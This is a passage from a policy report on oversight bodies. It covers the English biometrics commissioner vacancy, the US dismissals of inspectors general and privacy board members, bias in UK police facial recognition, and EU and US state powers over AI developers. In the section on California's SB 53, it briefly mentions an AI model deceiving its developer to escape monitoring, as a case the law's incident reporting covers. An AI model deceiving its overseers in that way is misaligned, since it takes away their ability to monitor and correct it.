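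Police may ask to withhold information from the person concerned, for example to protect a witness. Some of these requests could not wait for a new commissioner, so the office's head of policy approved eight while the post was empty. Whitelaw later reviewed 18 applications in which the office had agreed to withhold information, and found that each person had been told enough for her to decide the applications fairly. The official seems to have handled the requests well, but Parliament had given these decisions to an independent commissioner.

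Whitelaw's four months in the post also showed that a sitting commissioner can do more than casework. About a fifth of the applications concern children, who have an adult to support them. She noticed that at least one force told this adult that it had applied, but not what the child was accused of. In September she wrote to the police chiefs' lead on children, who had agreed by the end of October that forces needed clearer guidance.

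She sent her report to the Home Secretary on 31 October 2025, but it came out on 19 May 2026, so the public learned the size of the backlog more than six months after she had measured it. Plastow could have put similar figures before the Scottish Parliament himself.

### Whether appointment by parliament would have helped

A minister who appoints an overseer of the police can weaken the office by being slow to fill a vacancy. The Scottish Act makes this harder because Parliament's management body, rather than the government, has the power to appoint an acting commissioner. But the body "may" use that power and is not required to. A parliament can also be slow or divided, as Czechia's unfilled oversight body shows. A law requiring an acting appointment within a few weeks would be a stronger safeguard than either system has.

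The Scottish office's cleaner record does not prove that its method of appointment works better. It oversees one police force, while the English office deals with more than 40 and also handles national security cases from Scotland and Northern Ireland. Plastow does not approve individual decisions, so a vacancy in Scotland would delay reviews and complaints without creating a measurable backlog. Scottish law was also stricter about keeping unconvicted people's DNA long before his office existed, so it is hard to credit the office with the difference in police conduct.

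Scotland has not yet had to replace a commissioner. Plastow must leave by 11 April 2029, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Annual Update* (2025), and cannot serve again.

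## Removal of oversight officers in the United States, 2025 to 2026

President Trump dismissed 20 oversight officers soon after returning to office in January 2025. Seventeen were inspectors general, each of whom oversees one federal department or agency from inside. The other three were members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes across the government. Removing the Scottish commissioner, by contrast, takes a two-thirds vote of Parliament.

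### Two American models

Congress created the inspectors general in 1978. The Washington Times (2025) traces the idea to the Watergate scandal, after which Congress wanted independent auditors inside the departments. An inspector general has a right to all of a department's records, can demand documents from outside companies, and reports to both Congress and the department head. The president appoints inspectors general with the Senate's consent and may dismiss them. After Trump dismissed two in 2020, saying he had lost confidence in them, Congress tightened the conditions for dismissal. Law & Crime reported that under a 2022 amendment the president must give Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" as well as 30 days' notice.

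The Board grew out of a recommendation by the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). It began in 2004 as part of the president's office, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. Members can read classified files and interview officials in any executive department. But the Board cannot make rules, decide claims or bind anyone, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

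### What the Board did when it had members

In June 2013, newspapers used Snowden's documents to reveal that the National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long. Members of Congress asked the Board to investigate, and it examined the programme's legal basis and the cases that officials cited as successes.

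The Board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. By three votes to two, the Board also concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it. A federal appeals court reached the same legal conclusion in May 2015, and the next month Congress passed an Act that stopped the bulk collection.

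Lawsuits and a separate panel of presidential advisers had also pushed for the same outcome, so the Board deserves only part of the credit. Its finding about the programme's results mattered because its members had studied the classified cases, so officials could not dismiss it as guesswork. But the Board opened its inquiry only after Snowden had exposed the programme, which had been running for years.

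Between early 2008 and October 2018, the Board was unable to work for more than six years in total, under presidents of both parties. It had no members from early 2008 to August 2012, and fewer than the three it needs for a quorum from January 2017 to October 2018. Oversight lapsed without any dismissals, as it did during the vacancy in England and Wales.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, a White House personnel official began emailing the Board's Democratic members, asking them to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten did not resign, and the White House dismissed them along with Sharon Bradford Franklin. The orders did not accuse them of wrongdoing, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Franklin's term was due to end days later and she did not sue, MeriTalk reported. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained on the Board.

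Trump fired the 17 inspectors general on 24 January. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that they included those of all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* adds that agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Trump had not given Congress the notice or the detailed reasons that the 2022 amendment required.

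### The inspectors general in court

Eight of the inspectors general sued in February 2025. Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, as FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reported, but in September she refused to reinstate them. To get their jobs back, they had to show harm that money could not repair. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her ruling that being unable to work for 30 days did not qualify. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

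By the end of May 2025, Trump had nominated successors at four of the eight agencies. Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided a related dispute. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial. The inspectors general may still receive back pay, but that would not restore independent scrutiny of their agencies.

The notice rule was meant to give Congress time to question a dismissal before it took effect. It depended on the president obeying it, because no court issued an order when he disobeyed.

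### The Board members in court

LeBlanc and Felten's case was different because the 2007 Act does not expressly limit the president's power to dismiss Board members. In May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the Board's structure and purpose implied such a limit, and ordered that LeBlanc and Felten be reinstated. Forty-one days later, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended the order while it considered the government's appeal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the judges reasoned that the president can dismiss officers of this rank at will unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

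The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the 2007 Act. The Justice Department argued it was implausible that Congress had rewritten so much of the law without stating such an important limit on removal (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). Eleven members of Congress replied that their predecessors had deliberately put the Board outside White House control (MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025)). The text gives both arguments some support, because the original law said that members served at the president's pleasure, and Congress deleted those words in 2007 without replacing them.

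The appeals court paused the case in October 2025 to wait for the Supreme Court, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC's statute, unlike the Board's, expressly allowed the president to dismiss members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Trump dismissed Slaughter without claiming to have cause.

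On 29 June 2026, the court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the court had upheld the same limit. The ruling depends on whether an agency uses executive power, which it does when it carries out an Act of Congress against private parties, for instance by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing.

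| Kind of office | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| FTC commissioners | The president may dismiss them at will |
| Members of other commissions with executive power | Probably the same |
| Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank | Still protected, under a separate decision the same day |
| Judges of specialist courts outside the main judiciary, such as the Tax Court | Undecided |
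| "Inferior officers", who work under a more senior official | Undecided |

The ruling quickly affected other agencies. The next day, the court declined to hear an appeal by a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides federal employment disputes (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). By 10 July, Trump had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission (Blacksberg 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*).

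The Board's case was still open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the dismissed members. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that a D.C. Circuit panel considered the president's power over two small government boards on 17 November.

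Felten can no longer return to the Board under his old term, which ended in January 2025, because the law let him stay for at most another year. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he returned and Williams were the only other member, the Board would still be one member short of a quorum.

### The case for removal

Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to one person. *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State* (Lucas and O'Neil, 2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's account of how the founders considered giving it to a council instead and rejected the idea. No president can do all the work alone, so officials use the power on the president's behalf. If the president cannot dismiss them, voters who dislike what an agency does have nobody to vote out. Roberts wrote that officials are accountable to the president "and the President to the people" only if the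 president can dismiss them (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*).

The argument applies to overseers too. Board members see some of the government's most sensitive secrets and can influence which surveillance programmes continue. A member who shows poor judgement but commits no misconduct could stay in office for years if the law allows dismissal only for cause.

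### The case for tenure

The Constitution provides for impeachment by Congress but does not otherwise say who may remove executive officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Justice Sotomayor added in her dissent that the founders did not debate the question at the Constitutional Convention and that independent agencies date back to 1887. Even Justice Gorsuch, who sided with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had expected presidents to control them.

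Roberts's reasoning is weakest for officials whose job is to investigate the president's own administration. Voters can punish a president for unlawful surveillance only if they find out about it, and a president who can dismiss the investigator can keep them from finding out.

The Board also has a better legal argument than the FTC, because it does not regulate private parties. Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and advising Congress is one of the Board's main tasks. But the Board also advises the president, which the government calls a purely executive function. Roberts's examples of offices without executive power were the courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). A body that reported only to Congress would have a stronger claim to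 protection from removal.

The ruling therefore makes it hard to give an American overseer both secure tenure and binding powers, which the Dutch and German overseers have. An office that could give orders to companies would be using executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its head at will. This would apply to a regulator of AI developers, such as those proposed in current bills in Congress.

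### What stopped and what carried on

Without a quorum, the Board cannot open investigations or issue reports, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group. The Board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024, but after the dismissals it could not follow up with a Board report. Its staff kept working and published a report on facial recognition at airport checkpoints in May 2025. A staff report can be useful, but it lacks the authority of one approved by a vote of members from both parties.

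The quorum rule made the dismissals more damaging. LeBlanc and Felten alleged in their lawsuit that the purpose was to deny the Board a quorum. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a president's control over regulators, since a commission without enough members cannot act. That might restrain a president who wants to use a regulator against companies. But when a body oversees the government, its inability to act benefits a president who wants less scrutiny.

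The inspectors general's offices were less vulnerable. They have permanent staffs of auditors and investigators, and when an inspector general leaves, the deputy normally takes over until the president fills the post. Audits could therefore continue. But the acting head decides which new inquiries to open, knowing that the previous inspector general was removed.

### Whether European reliance on the Board helped

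European law allows companies to send personal data freely to another country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. In 2023 the Commission approved a framework for transfers to the United States, partly because the Board would review how American intelligence agencies applied new safeguards for Europeans' data. Thousands of companies use the framework, so the US government had a commercial reason to keep the Board working.

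That did not prevent the dismissals. In a letter published by the Brennan Center (2025), a coalition of campaign groups warned Congress that weakening the Board made a European court more likely to strike down the framework. But in September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. The court assessed American safeguards as they stood in 2023, before Trump dismissed the members, so the ruling did not settle whether the framework is still adequate without a working Board.

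Foreign reliance on an oversight board gives its members weak protection against dismissal. A president can dismiss a member by email. The Commission can suspend the framework in response, but this would hurt European companies as well as American ones, and a court challenge can take years.

### Which guarantees survive a hostile president

Access rights and reporting duties remained in law, but officers who could no longer enter the building could make little use of them. Fixed terms did not protect the officers. LeBlanc had three years left in his term when Trump dismissed him, and the extra year that the law allowed Felten ran out while their case was still in court. The requirement for members from both parties gave the Board credibility in 2014, but it did not stop Trump from dismissing only the Democrats.

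The Senate can still reject an unsuitable nominee, but it cannot reinstate an officer the president has dismissed, and a long confirmation fight leaves the post empty.

An officer who belongs to Congress is better protected. The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and serves a single 15-year term. Congress can, but only by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds listed in law. The office's power is limited, however. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so the Comptroller General can investigate and report but cannot order an agency to stop. The office can sue for records that an agency withholds, but not for those about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

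Congress could also have a court or a department head appoint an overseer as an inferior officer. The Supreme Court has upheld limits on dismissing some inferior officers, but *Slaughter* leaves it unclear whether those decisions still stand.

A more promising approach would be to make the government's powers depend on having a working overseer. In the Netherlands, the agencies could make little use of several new powers until CTIVD had the staff to supervise their use. Congress could similarly make some surveillance powers lapse if the Board goes without a quorum for more than, say, 90 days. The president could still dismiss the members, but would have a reason to replace them quickly. The rule could not guarantee independent replacements, and Congress would have to override a likely veto or persuade a president to sign it.

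## Police facial recognition and the watchdog proposed for it, 2024 to 2026

The American overseers lost their access when they lost their posts. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), kept all its powers, but for more than a year nobody told it that software used by every police force was biased by race, sex and age.

### Bias in the Police National Database

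The software searches about 19 million custody photographs for faces similar to an unknown suspect's and returns those that score above a set threshold. A trained operator checks them for a real match, and an investigating officer is then supposed to find other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

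The Home Office commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory in winter 2023. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported, based on internal police documents, that police chiefs learned the first results in September 2024. The software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a black person or someone aged 40 or under.

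The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also reduced the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and a month later the council reversed the decision.

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches without a possible match. Much of what the forces lost was probably false leads. The 56% included searches that returned only the wrong people, and reviewers had found evidence of a real match in just 2% of Police Scotland's facial searches. The figure may be higher elsewhere, because many Scottish custody photographs were too poor to search.

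The police had a case for the lower threshold, since a possible match is only a lead and missing a violent offender also does harm. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

### What the laboratory measured

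The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) evaluates the software, which is made by the company Cognitec. The method was similar to the one the laboratory used in 2023 on another company's software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

Tests of this kind use photographs of people whose identities the testers know. In some searches the person is in the database, and the testers count how often the software finds them. At the setting the police used, it found them more than 99% of the time. In other searches the person is not in the database, so anyone the software suggests is a *false positive*.

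The false positive rates at the setting tested were reportedly 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. In 10,000 searches for each group, all for people not on file, that would mean 550, 400 and 4 searches that returned the wrong person. Wilding and Boffey reported that at some settings black women triggered false positives almost 100 times as often as white women.

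The Home Office called this a bias "in a limited set of circumstances". Both the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold forces were using, so outsiders could not work out how often real searches went wrong.

### Who was told, and when

The Home Office had earlier warnings. It updated the software in 2021, and its own tests in 2022 found more false positives among women than among men, as well as differences between racial groups.

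The ICO learned of the bias only in the last week of November 2025, a few days before the Home Office published the findings. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

No reporting duty clearly applied. Organisations must report some personal data breaches to the ICO, but a breach means a failure of security, and the software was working as built. They must also consult the ICO about risks they cannot sufficiently reduce, but that duty applies before they start using the data, and police had been running these searches for a decade.

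Other overseers were no better placed to learn of the bias. The Biometrics Commissioner's remit did not cover custody photographs, and the post became vacant in August 2024, a month before the chiefs learned of the bias. The Scottish commissioner's joint review of facial searches had relied on American tests from 2019. William Webster, who became Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner that November, said the case showed that oversight needs "the timely publication of relevant research". He asked the Home Office to consider how regulators would hear about known risks of bias in future.

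### The Home Office's reply and what inspectors found

The Home Office replied that it had already bought new software, due for trials in early 2026, and that the police had reissued their training and guidance. It added that a trained person reviews every result. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a wrong match.

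The department asked the police inspectorate to check, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, whether the safeguards worked. The inspectors reported in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of their findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some had not made enough further enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Staff had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces.

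These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, because human checks can make up for biased software only if the people doing them know that the software is often wrong. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, 14 years after the High Court ruled against the police on the same issue.

The inspectors still found bias in the software more than two years after police chiefs first learned of the problem. The replacement will be available to forces from 2027. In 2025 the Home Office said that the new software "can be used at settings" without significant differences between groups. By November 2026 it was calling the software "without bias". The earlier wording is more informative because bias can depend on the settings. The old software was also much less biased at a higher threshold, but the police chose the lower one.

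### The Information Commissioner's powers and audits

Data protection law covers any police use of facial recognition to identify living people. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* lists what the regulator can do:

- An *information notice* requires an organisation to hand over information or documents.
- An *assessment notice* imposes a compulsory audit. The ICO also carries out voluntary ones.
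- An *enforcement notice* orders an organisation to put a breach right, and can require it to stop using the data.
- A *reprimand* is a formal finding that an organisation broke the law, and a *penalty notice* is a fine.

A new Act will soon let the ICO commission technical reports and compel witnesses to attend interviews. The power to stop an activity is stronger than any the Surveillance Camera Commissioner has, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner mostly cannot order a stop once a warrant is in force.

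The ICO has used its strongest powers against both suppliers and the police. In 2022 it issued an enforcement notice against Clearview AI, whose face searches the Canadian police had used. In October 2026 it issued the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for reporting shop crime, according to *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026).

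The ICO has relied mainly on audits to oversee police facial recognition. It announced the first, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, in August 2025 (ICO, 2025). The published summary gave the priority of each recommendation and whether it concerned live or retrospective searches, but Computer Weekly found no further specifics, so the public could not tell what needed fixing.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that audits of Essex and Leicestershire followed. Before the auditors arrived, Essex Police had found possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its live facial recognition, one of the few cases in which a force has done so on its own.

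By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. These covered basic matters such as senior oversight, training, record-keeping, image retention, and checks for accuracy and bias. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the forces accepted all the recommendations at least partially, but it is unclear how many they accepted in full.

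*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that forces complied better on live facial recognition than on retrospective searches. Public attention may be part of the reason, since passers-by and campaigners can see a camera van, but hardly anyone outside the police sees a database search.

Auditing forces one at a time is also a poor way to find a fault in national software. When the ICO published its first audit, 11 months after the chiefs learned of the bias, it still did not know about it. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* noted that the ICO was examining the problem in March 2026. The ICO could demand the test results with an information notice, but it had no particular reason to do so until it knew of the bias.

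### The consultation of 2025 to 2026

On 4 December 2025, the day it published the laboratory's findings, the Home Office opened a consultation on a new law for police use of biometrics. It proposed merging the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner with the Forensic Science Regulator into one body. It suggested giving this body powers such as demanding information, issuing compliance notices and seeking injunctions. It also asked when police should be able to run facial searches of other government records, such as passport and immigration databases.

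Almost everyone agreed that a law was needed, including Brian Plastow, the Scottish commissioner. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) called the matter especially urgent because the government planned to expand police use. People disagreed about how much the law should forbid and who should enforce it.

Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, wanted the strictest limits. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argued for prohibiting facial recognition in most cases. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed legislation modelled on the EU's AI Act, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses.

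Webster proposed three levels of control:

1. For low-risk uses, an organisation would follow a code of practice and submit to audits.
2. For medium-risk uses, it would also send the regulator evidence that the technology worked.
3. For high-risk uses, it would need the regulator's prior approval.

Webster also wanted certain activities to be criminal offences unless the user met the conditions in the law, as with interception under the Investigatory Powers Act. Police would then need a legal basis before using a new tool. Under the present arrangements, they have often started before establishing one, as they did with custody photographs.

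The ICO was less definite about prior approval. It agreed that riskier uses need more safeguards, but thought the right level of authorisation depended on what the police were asking to do.

The ICO did not object to merging the two existing offices, but its main objection was to giving one body all the oversight functions. Data protection law would still apply, so two regulators could give a police force contradictory instructions. If the government reduced the ICO's role instead, the EU might decide that Britain no longer protected personal data adequately, which would disrupt the exchange of police information. Webster wanted the new body to have "regulatory primacy" over law enforcement. The ICO and Webster were each defending a larger role for their own office or its successor, but the overlap is a real problem. In Germany, the government could turn away the data protection commissioner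 by pointing to another overseer.

They also disagreed about who should write the rules. Webster wanted the regulator to be responsible for the codes of practice and keep them up to date. The ICO preferred ministers to write them and Parliament to approve them, because it thought elected politicians should resolve conflicts between legal duties. It also warned that regulators usually cannot enforce codes directly and have to rely on the legislation behind them.

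JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the framework to cover every public body that enforces the law, such as local councils and the tax and benefits authorities. Webster wanted it to cover private organisations working on crime prevention or public safety as well. The ICO thought uses outside law enforcement needed more consultation first.

The Home Office promised in its consultation paper (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, but it took almost 38. In June 2026, while still waiting for the response, digital rights groups sent the department a joint letter on the minimum protections they expected, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported.

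### The proposal of November 2026

The government set out its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises one independent body that will "consolidate and expand" the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that the government will consult the new watchdog in writing a statutory code for the police. The technology will have to pass rigorous, independent tests for bias. Police may use it only where doing so is proportionate and based on intelligence, for example when officers believe that wanted people could be in an area. In extreme cases, the watchdog can seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology.

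The government has paid to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. It cites a pilot in Croydon, south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in about six months and crime fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are direct evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the government's announcement includes no comparison with similar places that had no cameras.

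The changes depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet laid before Parliament on 17 November. That day, in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail in several key areas. The table checks the announcement against the eight questions used for every office in this report. Its entry on scope also draws on EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

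| Question | In the announcement | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct? | Police and other public bodies in England and Wales, for law enforcement and some safeguarding work; a separate code for businesses | Who enforces the business code, and whether the Home Office is covered when it supplies software |
| Access | Power to monitor compliance | Whether staff may enter premises and search systems |
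| Reporting duties | None | Whether police must report bias, wrong matches or changes of setting |
| Power to stop | Court injunction in extreme cases | Whether the body can also issue compliance notices |
| Publication | Recommendations to ministers | Whether it can publish reports without a minister's consent |
| Appointment and removal | An "independent" body | Who appoints and removes its head, and who acts during a vacancy |
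| Money and staff | No figures | Whether resources will match its duties |
| Technical skill | Advice on standards; independent tests for bias | Who runs the tests and who decides whether a technology is acceptable |

Webster asked about business users, resources, expertise and who judges each technology. He also asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. Where they are placed affects how long they last, because a minister can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act.

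### How far an injunction would help

An injunction has advantages over an order from the watchdog. A judge hears both sides, and a police force that ignores the injunction is in contempt of court. Regulators also make mistakes, as the Dutch review board did when it misread the scope of a military intelligence request.

But a court will normally grant an order only for a breach of a legal duty. The ICO's warning about codes matters because, if the Act does not make it unlawful to break the code, the watchdog may have no case to bring. Going to court is also slow, and the police could keep using the technology in the meantime unless the judge granted a temporary order.

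A watchdog that could act only in extreme cases would have little influence over ordinary ones. The Forensic Science Regulator and Scotland's commissioner can already issue compliance notices and go to court if the police ignore them. Unless the new body inherits the regulator's power to issue these notices and can use it for facial recognition, it will have no practical first step before an injunction and will in this respect be weaker than one of the offices it replaces.

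Based on the details announced so far, the plan would not have prevented the database case. The software had been independently tested for bias. The problem arose afterwards, when the police chiefs received the results, changed the threshold and changed it back, without any outsider knowing. An injunction against a police force would also have targeted the wrong body, because the Home Office had bought the software and provided the database to every force.

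A better rule would require the police and the Home Office to send the watchdog every test result and threshold change within a few days. Under that rule, if the post had been filled, the watchdog would have seen the findings in September 2024 and could have challenged the reversal a month later.

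## Powers to inspect AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Britain's planned biometrics watchdog would mainly check the organisations that use facial recognition. The European Union has also given a public authority powers over companies that build AI. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and AI systems with particular uses, such as sorting job applications. The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most of the other systems.

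### The AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested each model. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

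The Commission has four main powers:

1. **Documents.** It can ask a developer for its documentation and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.
2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer may have to provide access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
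3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can tell a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** A developer that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a corrective measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

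The Act calls the first three of these "requests", but the fines make them close to orders. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so there was little record to judge them by.

The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention searching a developer's offices or interviewing its staff, even though staff knew more than the overseer in both MI5 cases. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company that uses a powerful new model only in its own laboratories may therefore have to tell the AI Office little about it.

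A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Developers that sign it agree to assess systemic risks during development as well as after release. The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

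### National authorities, police and border agencies

National authorities can inspect the documentation and training data of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, welfare, policing and border control. They can also inspect a system's source code if other checks have not shown whether it complies. They can order the company to correct the system or take it off the market.

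A *deployer* (an organisation that uses an AI system) must also have competent people oversee a high-risk system, keep the system's logs for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities. Before a public body first uses such a system, it must assess how the system could affect people's rights. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents that the Act requires. If these do not show whether there has been a breach of the law, they can ask the national authority to arrange a test of the system.

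Such a test could have exposed the racial bias in Britain's custody photograph software even if the police had not volunteered the results. But most duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the application is rejected, they must stop and delete the data.

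The rule for retrospective searches is looser. Police looking for a particular suspect will need permission within 48 hours, but they won't need it when first trying to identify someone from evidence directly linked to the crime. That exception could cover much of what British forces do with custody photographs, such as searching them for a face recorded by a shop's camera.

The public will also learn less about these uses than about others. High-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are listed in a closed section of the EU's register. If one of these agencies develops its own system, the technical documents stay on its premises, where only inspectors with security clearance may see them. In most countries the inspectors should come from the data protection authority, which at least has experience examining police databases.

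The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs them. National overseers such as CTIVD therefore remain responsible for inspecting the intelligence agencies' own tools. If police borrow an exempt system for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

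American states have concentrated on making developers disclose information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, sees signs of a consensus on laws that require companies to write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and manage severe risks. California passed the first such law, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much of SB 53.

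| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| What the state publishes | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office |
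| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

New York's deadline is much shorter, but developers can still delay reporting because the period begins only when the developer has determined that an incident took place. MI5's deadline for reporting errors had the same weakness. California sets an additional 24-hour deadline for incidents that put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

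California defines a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, or a loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that broke into a government website and copied personal records.

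Two other provisions of SB 53 are more useful to an overseer. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, the subject on which Europe's rules are weakest. And when a developer removes trade secrets or other sensitive details from a document it has to publish, it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years, so that an investigator can request it during that time.

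Under both laws, officials still depend on what developers report. Neither law gives officials the right to test a model themselves, so they would have trouble recognising an incomplete report or an unreported incident.

### Three bills in Congress

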